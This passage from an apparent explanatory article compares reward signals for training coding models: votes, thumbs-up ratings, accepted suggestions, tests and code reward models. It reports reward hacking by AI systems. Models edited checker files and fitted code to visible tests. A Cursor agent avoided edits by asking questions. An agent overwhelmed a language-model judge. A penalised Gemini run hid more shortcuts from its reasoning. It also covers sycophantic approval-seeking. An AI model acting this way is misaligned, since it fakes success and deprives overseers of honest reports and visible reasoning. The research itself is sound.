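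According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article on the episode, some testers felt before launch that the updated model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it because trials with users had gone well. OpenAI says those trials measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The trials and the added reward therefore relied partly on the same kind of feedback, so a model that had learned to earn thumbs-up ratings would tend to do well on both.

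This account comes from the company itself and describes several simultaneous changes, so it can't show how much the thumbs ratings contributed. It is good evidence that optimisation can raise approval in ways that users dislike on reflection, but it covers conversation in general and doesn't measure whether programming answers became less correct.

Thumbs avoid some of the problems with Stack Overflow votes. They rate answers that the model itself wrote, so a reward model trained on them doesn't have to extrapolate from human writing. Raters also don't see a ranking first, so position can't distort their ratings as it does on a Stack Exchange page. But a thumb usually comes from one person, the asker, who may hold the misconception that the answer should correct. Because the chat is private, no later reader can test the code and leave a comment or a downvote, as they could on a public page.

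### Suggestions that programmers accept

Coding assistants collect a different signal, whether the programmer uses the code. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, uses this signal to train its Tab model, which predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. The programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, who work at Cursor, report that Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. They say Cursor releases new versions of the model to users several times a day and trains on which suggestions they accept or reject.

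Rewarding acceptance also teaches the model when to suggest nothing. If an accepted suggestion earned 3 points, a rejected one lost 1 and making no suggestion earned 0, a suggestion would be worth making only if its chance of acceptance was above 25%. Jackson and colleagues report that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If that increase is relative to the old rate, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The benefit was mostly fewer unwanted interruptions. That makes the tool more useful, but a higher acceptance rate doesn't mean the accepted code had fewer bugs.

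Programmers accept or reject suggestions very quickly. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of this kind of training, in which a suggestion counts as rejected if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. The reward comes directly from the user's response, so there is no prediction error from a separate reward model. But in ten seconds a programmer can check only whether a line looks right. If the programmer stops to look up an unfamiliar function, a correct suggestion counts as rejected before they finish checking it.

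| Feedback | Who gives it | When | What that person can check | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on Stack Overflow | Users with enough reputation | Minutes to years after posting | Rival answers, comments, and the code if they run it | Approval, and some usefulness |
| Thumb in a chat | Usually the asker | Often straight after reading | Whether the reply seems to address the question | Approval |
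| Accepted suggestion | The programmer at work | Within seconds | Whether the next lines look right | Approval, and some usefulness |
| Edit that stays in the code | The programmer at work | After further work | Whether the code was good enough to keep | Usefulness |

The last kind of feedback helps train Composer, Cursor's coding agent, which can change several parts of a project by itself. Cursor turns users' responses into rewards and releases a retrained version about every five hours. It reports that with this training the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Both gains are small, but they depend on what users did after working with the code, so they are better evidence of usefulness than a click made within seconds.

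Composer also learned to exploit the reward. It sometimes issued broken tool calls (malformed requests to run a command or edit a file) because the system had left these failures out of the training data and so never penalised them. Cursor fixed this by counting them as negative examples. Later, Composer began to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Some of the questions were helpful, but nothing in the reward stopped the trend, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply until Cursor noticed the drop in its monitoring and changed the reward.

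In both cases the agent exploited gaps in how the system turned users' behaviour into a number, without needing to convince anyone that wrong code was right. The team could see the symptoms in its own statistics. Wrong code that users happily keep, such as the Java code that accepts any security certificate, would be harder to notice because it would count as a success on every measure in the table.

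## Tests and code-specific reward models in place of votes

Votes, thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, and accepted suggestions record what people thought of an answer. When an answer contains code, developers can instead run the code and base the reward on the result.

### Reward from running the code

The developers supply a set of tests, each with an input and the correct output. The training system runs the code from the policy's answer in a sandbox (an isolated environment with limits on time and memory) and compares its outputs with the correct ones. Usually the reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, so a program that crashes or runs too long gets 0. Some systems instead reward the share of tests passed. PPO or a similar algorithm then trains the policy to increase this reward, just as it would with a reward model's score. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable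 rewards (RLVR).

Suppose the tests for the list question use the inputs `[]`, `[5, 5]`, `[1, 2, 2, 3]` and `[3, 1, 3, 2]`. Answer A, `list(dict.fromkeys(items))`, passes all four. Answer B, `list(set(items))`, fails only the last, so it gets 0 under the strict rule and 0.75 under the other. Without the last test, B would get full reward under both. A fifth test with the input `[[1], [1]]` would make A fail, because Python can't use a list as a dictionary key. The question doesn't cover lists of lists, so the test writer decides which answers count as correct.

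Passing a set of tests is also weaker evidence of correctness than it looks. If a program is wrong on 1% of possible inputs, 25 randomly chosen tests will all miss the fault 78% of the time, and 100 tests will miss it 37% of the time. Test writers can improve these odds by choosing inputs likely to expose faults. But training makes a pass weaker evidence, because it makes the model more likely to produce any wrong program that passes.

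With this reward, B's friendly explanation doesn't raise its score, and a false explanation doesn't lower the score, because the tests check only the code. Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk had the opposite problem when they removed code from their Stack Overflow data and graded only the prose. Tests can't grade an answer that recommends one database over another, explains an error message or advises a beginner to restructure a project.

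Much real code is also hard to test. *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) points out that tests need self-contained code, while most code depends on other files, libraries or services. Languages such as Rust, Go and Swift compile a whole module at once, which makes an isolated piece hard to run. Timing a program to reward speed gives noisy results unless the machine is tightly controlled. Security is even harder to test. The Java code that accepts every certificate connects to the server successfully, so it passes any test that checks only whether the connection works. Static analysers, which search code for known dangerous patterns without running it, catch some of these faults but miss those that depend on other parts of a program.

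### Raw test results or a learned score

The Chinese developer DeepSeek has argued both for and against using test results directly as the reward. In its 2024 report on DeepSeek-Coder-V2, a programming model, the company noted that some training problems had only a few tests, which left cases uncovered and made the pass-or-fail signal noisy. The team therefore trained a reward model on compiler and test results and used its scores as the reward. On two in-house sets of problems from LeetCode, a site with programming exercises, this worked better than training on the raw results.

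A learned score could help because it combines evidence from different problems. Suppose the tests for one problem never include an empty list. The raw reward can't distinguish a program that handles an empty list from one that crashes on it. A reward model trained on similar programs that failed fuller tests for other problems might give the program that crashes a lower score.

For DeepSeek-R1 (2025), a reasoning model from the same company, the team instead used fixed rules, such as whether a program passed its tests, in the main reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. They avoided neural reward models there, writing that such models may suffer from reward hacking in large-scale training and that retraining them takes extra computing power and complicates the process. The first version of their report gave no measurements to support this. A later version, published in *Nature*,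 included a run in which the score from a reward model for helpfulness rose while results on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, fell. The team did use reward models for general requests, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training.

These results are compatible, because a learned score can beat sparse tests over a limited run and still fail when a run continues. Both results would be expected from Gao and colleagues' curves, in which quality rises and then falls. The helpfulness model in the R1 run learned from preferences rather than test results, so its failure is weak evidence of how the 2024 reward model would have fared.

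A policy can exploit a missing test only on the problem that lacks it, but a reward model that overrates some style of code may do so on every problem, so a policy that finds this weakness can exploit it throughout training. Developers can also add a missing test once they know about it, whereas correcting a reward model requires collecting more data and retraining.

By 2026, practice was closer to R1's. DeepSeek-V4, for example, reserves its generative reward model for tasks that are hard to check. *Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) reports that learned verifiers (models that judge whether an answer is correct) have become common in training for mathematics and science, but that developers still rely mainly on execution for code, which it attributes to the cost of training good verifiers.

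Reliable tests are also hard to obtain. *Aletheia* describes self-contained code with tests as scarce even in competitive programming, where problems come with exact specifications. Developers often ask a language model to write more tests, but generated tests can miss cases or require the wrong output. In *Aletheia*'s experiments, Venkatkrishna and colleagues kept only problems whose tests accepted more than 90% of users' correct submissions and rejected more than 90% of their incorrect ones. Tests that met this standard could still reject nearly one correct program in ten.

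The study trained verifiers with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters to pick the one fully correct program from a list of two to five, without running any of them. Small verifiers gained most from training on their own fresh judgements, while the largest gained most from reasoning at length before answering. At 14 billion parameters, a method based on DPO performed nearly as well as the full reinforcement learning recipe with less than a fifth of the compute. This may encourage the use of verifiers if compute requirements have held them back.

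### A reward model for more than correctness

Paul and colleagues built *Themis* to cover qualities that tests miss. It consists of a benchmark, a training set and a family of reward models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The benchmark has about 8,900 pairs of code samples in eight programming languages. In each pair, one sample is better than the other on one of five criteria: correctness, speed, memory use, readability or security.

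The training set has more than 350,000 pairs ranked by the same criteria. Some come from programming contests, and others from model-written answers to which the team added bugs. Many come from GitHub, where programmers record each change to a project with a short message. The team searched for single-file changes whose purpose matched one of the criteria, and treated the new version as better than the old one. A language model then wrote a request that the code could plausibly have answered.

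The reward models learn with the Bradley–Terry loss, and during most of the training an instruction specifies which criterion to apply. The loss also has two added terms. One trains the model to predict the text of the better version, much as Askell and colleagues did to stop their reward model from relying on trivial features. The other penalizes very large scores. Without these terms, the 8-billion-parameter model's overall accuracy fell from 89.8% to 87.2%.

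The table gives the percentage of benchmark pairs that each reward model ranked correctly. Guessing would give 50%.

| Reward model | Correctness | Speed | Memory use | Readability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene, 70 billion parameters | 87.7 | 67.1 | 77.2 | 75.5 | 78.3 |
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron, 70 billion | 88.8 | 61.3 | 66.4 | 65.8 | 73.3 |
| CodeScaler, 8 billion | 87.4 | 61.3 | 72.3 | 73.5 | 73.3 |
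| AceCodeRM, 32 billion | 73.7 | 57.9 | 40.5 | 46.4 | 49.6 |
| Themis, 0.6 billion | 77.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| Themis, 8 billion | 91.8 | 83.7 | 92.0 | 86.1 | 93.3 |
| Themis, 32 billion | 94.3 | 85.0 | 95.2 | 87.6 | 94.6 |

Paul and colleagues call existing reward models largely unusable for anything but correctness. This is fair for AceCodeRM, which was trained using test results and does no better than guessing on security. It is too harsh for Athene, a general-purpose model that got more than three quarters of the security pairs right. But all the older models did much worse on speed than on correctness.

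When trained only on correctness pairs, a signal similar to test results, the 8-billion-parameter model still reached 90.3% on correctness, but only 58.8% on speed and 62.3% on readability. Training on all five criteria together beat training on any single one, even when measured by that criterion.

The benchmark favoured the new models. About nine in ten of its readability and memory pairs, and more than three quarters of its security pairs, came from the same kind of GitHub search that supplied their training data. The team used different projects and earlier changes for training, so the models hadn't simply memorised the pairs. But they had learned what a typical GitHub improvement looks like, and their rivals mostly had not. Themis also led on speed, where only about 18% of the pairs came from GitHub, although some of the other speed pairs came from contest collections that also supplied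 its training data.

The benchmark results also raise a doubt about reward models that write out a judgement, which DeepSeek now prefers. Several of these scored below 50%. Paul and colleagues blame the coarse grades that such models give, because two versions that both get 4 out of 5 are tied. Scores with many decimal places rarely tie. However, these models worked without a reference answer, and a detailed rubric might separate the versions better.

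### Is a merged change better evidence than a vote?

For the benchmark, Paul and colleagues kept only changes that had been merged (accepted into a project's main version) and not reversed. Each project needed at least 15 stars (bookmarks from other users), five contributors and ten reported issues. Several language models also had to classify each change as having one clear purpose.

Suppose a project contains `list(set(items))`, a user complains that the menu items appear in the wrong order, and a programmer replaces the line with `list(dict.fromkeys(items))`. The merged change labels the new line as better than the old one, which the voters failed to do. Similarly, a change that makes an app check certificates produces a pair in which secure code is preferred to insecure code, for a stated reason. Such pairs are scarce in voting data, where the insecure version may have more votes.

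A merged change has other advantages. Someone responsible for the project has usually looked at it and will have to live with the result. Both versions do the same job in the same place, so neither has gained from being posted earlier or appearing higher on a page. The label refers to one quality, while a vote mixes correctness, clarity, tone and whatever else the voter noticed.

The label still depends on human approval, which can be inconsistent. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers (people who decide which changes a project accepts) to review changes to three open-source projects. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), it reported that they would have accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that the projects had already merged. Reviewers who read a change years later lack some of the original context, but disagreeing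 with about a third of the original decisions is still a lot.

Merged changes are also biased, because the better version is always the newer one. Fixes often add a check, a comment or a call to a more recent library, and a reward model could learn to favour those features whether or not they help. The Reddit pairs in which the worse answer was always machine-written have a similar problem. Pairs from merged changes are also successive versions of one file, which differ by a few lines, while a policy's answers to a question may take different approaches. Code from before 2021 goes out of date just as old Stack Overflow answers do. The language models that infer a change's purpose and write the matching request can also be wrong.

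A merged change is probably a better proxy than votes for security, memory use and maintainability, since most voters can't observe these qualities and a maintainer at least has reason to check them. It is nearly useless for judging whether an explanation helps a beginner, because GitHub changes contain no explanations written for beginners. Nobody seems to have trained two otherwise identical reward models, one on votes and one on merged changes, and compared the policies trained against them. The accuracy of Themis can't replace that test, because its training data mixed several sources.

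### Scores that change when the code does not

A reward model can rank ordinary pairs well and still respond to features unrelated to what the code does. Moon, Hwang and colleagues tested six language-model judges for this in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025). They took 200 beginner-level contest problems in each of five programming languages, with one correct and one incorrect human solution per problem, and removed the comments from the solutions. They then changed each program without altering its behaviour and asked the judges again whether it was correct.

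The table shows how often four of the judges approved Python programs with and without an added comment declaring the code correct.

| Judge | Correct code, no comment | Correct code, comment | Incorrect code, no comment | Incorrect code, comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.7% | 92.2% | 36.9% | 49.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7% | 88.1% | 36.5% | 48.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.2% | 82.8% | 19.3% | 34.7% |
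| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 49.0% | 83.3% | 16.5% | 41.9% |

The Llama judge approved incorrect programs with the comment almost as often as correct programs without it. A policy trained on that judge's verdicts could gain nearly as much reward from adding the comment as from solving the problem.

Comments could also hurt good code. A comment that described the wrong task lowered GPT-4o's approval of correct Python programs from 84.7% to 60.5%. Replacing meaningful variable names with 24 random letters should make a program harder to read, but it raised Gemini's approval of incorrect Python programs from 36.5% to 48.2%. Adding one unused function had no consistent effect, but adding eight raised Gemini's approval of incorrect programs to 53.4%, which may be another case of the preference for length.

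Larger judges weren't reliably more robust. Moon and colleagues also asked Gemini to write test cases before giving its verdict. This roughly halved the average shift on incorrect programs, but accuracy on the unaltered programs dropped from 71.6% to 66.8%. A judge that predicts a test's output instead of running the test can repeat its original mistake.

These judges are now old, and the study altered programs by hand instead of training a policy to find the alterations. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, reports a case from training. Its developers used an automatic checker that included a language-model judge as the reward. On search tasks, the agent learned to fill its output with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the judge and led it to accept wrong results. The developers stopped this by adding a general check on style, but, as with the fix for Composer's broken tool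 calls, only after someone had noticed the exploit.

Themis tested robustness with alterations of this kind, taken from *Aletheia*, with which it shares two authors. Each pair contained a correct program altered to look worse and an incorrect one altered to look better. In a second test, each model ranked 40 solutions to a contest problem. The first score below measures how well the model placed fully correct solutions in its top ten.

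| Reward model | Top-ten score, Python | Accuracy on altered Python pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Athene, 70 billion parameters | 29.3 | 54.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion | 91.4 | 57.7% |
| CodeScaler, 8 billion | 96.4 | 75.4% |
| Themis, 0.6 billion | 86.8 | 53.1% |
| Themis, 8 billion | 96.3 | 74.5% |
| Themis, 32 billion | 97.4 | 83.0% |

Athene was the most accurate of the older models on ordinary pairs, at 81% overall, but was barely better than guessing when the programs had misleading features. Accuracy on ordinary pairs is therefore a poor guide to a reward model's robustness. CodeScaler slightly outperformed the Themis model of the same size on both tests, so training on five criteria did not visibly improve robustness at that size.

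The largest Themis model still got 17% of the altered pairs wrong. Paul and colleagues tested their reward models on ranking and on altered code but didn't train a policy against them, so nobody yet knows how quickly a policy would learn to exploit these errors. Anyone who trained one this way would still have reason to use a KL penalty or an ensemble.

### Passing the tests without solving the problem

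Comments and variable names don't affect test results, since neither changes a program's output. But tests are still proxies, and even a full set covers only part of what a project needs. Wen and colleagues rewarded a policy for passing two simple tests, and it learned to write wrong programs that passed similar tests.

The METR study of maintainers measured this gap using AI-written changes for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that grades a change by running the project's tests. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed, even after METR adjusted for their tendency to reject some human-written changes. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and could not respond to a reviewer's comments as a human contributor would, so current agents might do better. But a policy rewarded only for passing the tests would get the same reward for a change that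 maintainers would reject as for one they would accept.

A more direct failure occurs when the model can change the tests. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduced a small environment to measure this. Each task is an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. The model can edit both its solution file and the file that checks the solution. The proxy reward is 1 if the check passes. The true reward, which was recorded but never used in training, is 1 only if the expression solves the original puzzle. Passing the check without solving the puzzle counts as a hack.

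When the researchers trained eight models directly by reinforcement learning, two learned to hack and the other six got better at the puzzle. They then tried the usual sequence of SFT followed by reinforcement learning. They collected 16,000 worked solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the check. Fewer than 200 of these (about 1.2%) were hacks, which o4-mini had produced without being asked to, mostly when it couldn't find a solution.

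The models almost never hacked after SFT, but that small share was enough to make several start within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B, which had not hacked when trained directly, ended up hacking 96% of the time when it gave its single most probable answer. True performance fell as hacking spread, so hacking was replacing a skill the policy already had. However, Llama 3.1 8B hardly ever hacked after the same preparation.

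The o4-mini data shows why filtering examples by the proxy is dangerous. The team had discarded every solution that failed the check, which is common practice, but the hacks stayed in the data because they passed. Selecting Stack Overflow answers by score for SFT has the same weakness.

Khalifa and colleagues tested whether the share of hacks in the SFT data mattered by fixing the data at 2,000 examples and making 5%, 10% or 20% of them hacks. In three smaller models, higher shares led to earlier hacking. One model with 3 billion parameters had a final hacking rate of about 19% with the lowest share and around half with the higher ones. Another eventually reached about 80% with all three shares.

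The hacking carried over to ordinary programming exercises. The team gave the trained models problems from HumanEval, a standard set of short Python tasks, with up to three tests visible and the rest hidden. A language model then checked for solutions merely fitted to the visible tests. Among solutions that passed those tests, the share flagged as hacks rose from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B. The models had learned a different exploit on the puzzle, so they seem to have picked up something more general than a single trick. The flags are imperfect, since the model's agreement with human judgments was only moderate to substantial (a kappa of 0.60 to 0.81).

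These were small models with write access to a test file. Developers can remove that access by keeping the tests where the policy can't change them. That doesn't help with missing tests, or with a policy that fits its code to the tests it can see.

### Penalising shortcuts

Khalifa and colleagues then tried to undo the hacking in Qwen2.5-7B. One method reduced the reward for a hack from 1 to 1 − p, with p set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. They could detect a hack without the correct answer by checking whether the model had altered something it should have left alone.

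A partial penalty leaves some incentive to hack. If the policy would solve a puzzle honestly with probability q, an honest attempt earns an average reward of q and a hack earns 1 − p. With p at 0.75, hacking earns more on any puzzle that the policy would solve less than a quarter of the time. In the experiment, all three penalties nevertheless brought hacking below 20%, and true performance recovered. The largest penalty also cut the share of flagged solutions on HumanEval from 38% to 15%.

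Instructions not to tamper with the tests reduced hacking faster than the penalties did but were less successful overall, because the stricter wording drove the true success rate to zero and the milder wording left it near 40%. Removing the hacks from the SFT data before reinforcement learning worked best. Hacking then stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles. This filtering requires an exact check of every example, though only once, and no such check exists for most programming questions.

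The penalty in *Countdown-Code* applied to the model's actions. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, unconnected with any released model, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally extended to the model's reasoning, the text it produces before its answer. During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

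If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Someone counting suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the accidental penalty on reasoning. This supports Google's view that the penalty caused the drop, though it was a single small run. Cheng (2026), who quotes the figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, adds that Gemini models have more control than OpenAI's models over what they write in their reasoning, so the effect might be weaker in other models.

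The written reasoning had become another proxy, and penalising it made it less useful for finding shortcuts. To discourage shortcuts, developers can more safely penalise the altered file or the failed hidden test, and leave the reasoning unpenalised so that it still helps them see what the model is doing.

### Votes, experts, tests and code reward models

| Signal | What it measures | What it misses | How policies or test alterations have exploited it |
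|---|---|---|---|
| Community votes | Whether readers found an answer helpful, mixed with its age, position and audience | Security, rare inputs, and changes since the vote | A reward model trained on votes gave high scores to empty code-block markers and to longer answers |
| Expert comparisons | Which answer a qualified person prefers after a limited check | Faults the expert has no time or means to find, and how much better one answer is | Wrong programs passed the few simple tests that evaluators with Python experience wrote |
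| Tests | Whether code gives the expected output on chosen inputs | Explanations, design, readability, most security faults, and inputs that nobody tested | Policies altered the check or the problem, or fitted their code to the visible tests |
| Code reward models | How closely code resembles versions that passed tests or that programmers preferred, by one or more criteria | What the code does when it runs, and errors shared by the training labels | Misleading changes to otherwise unchanged programs reversed many rankings, though these were constructed tests and not the result of training a policy |
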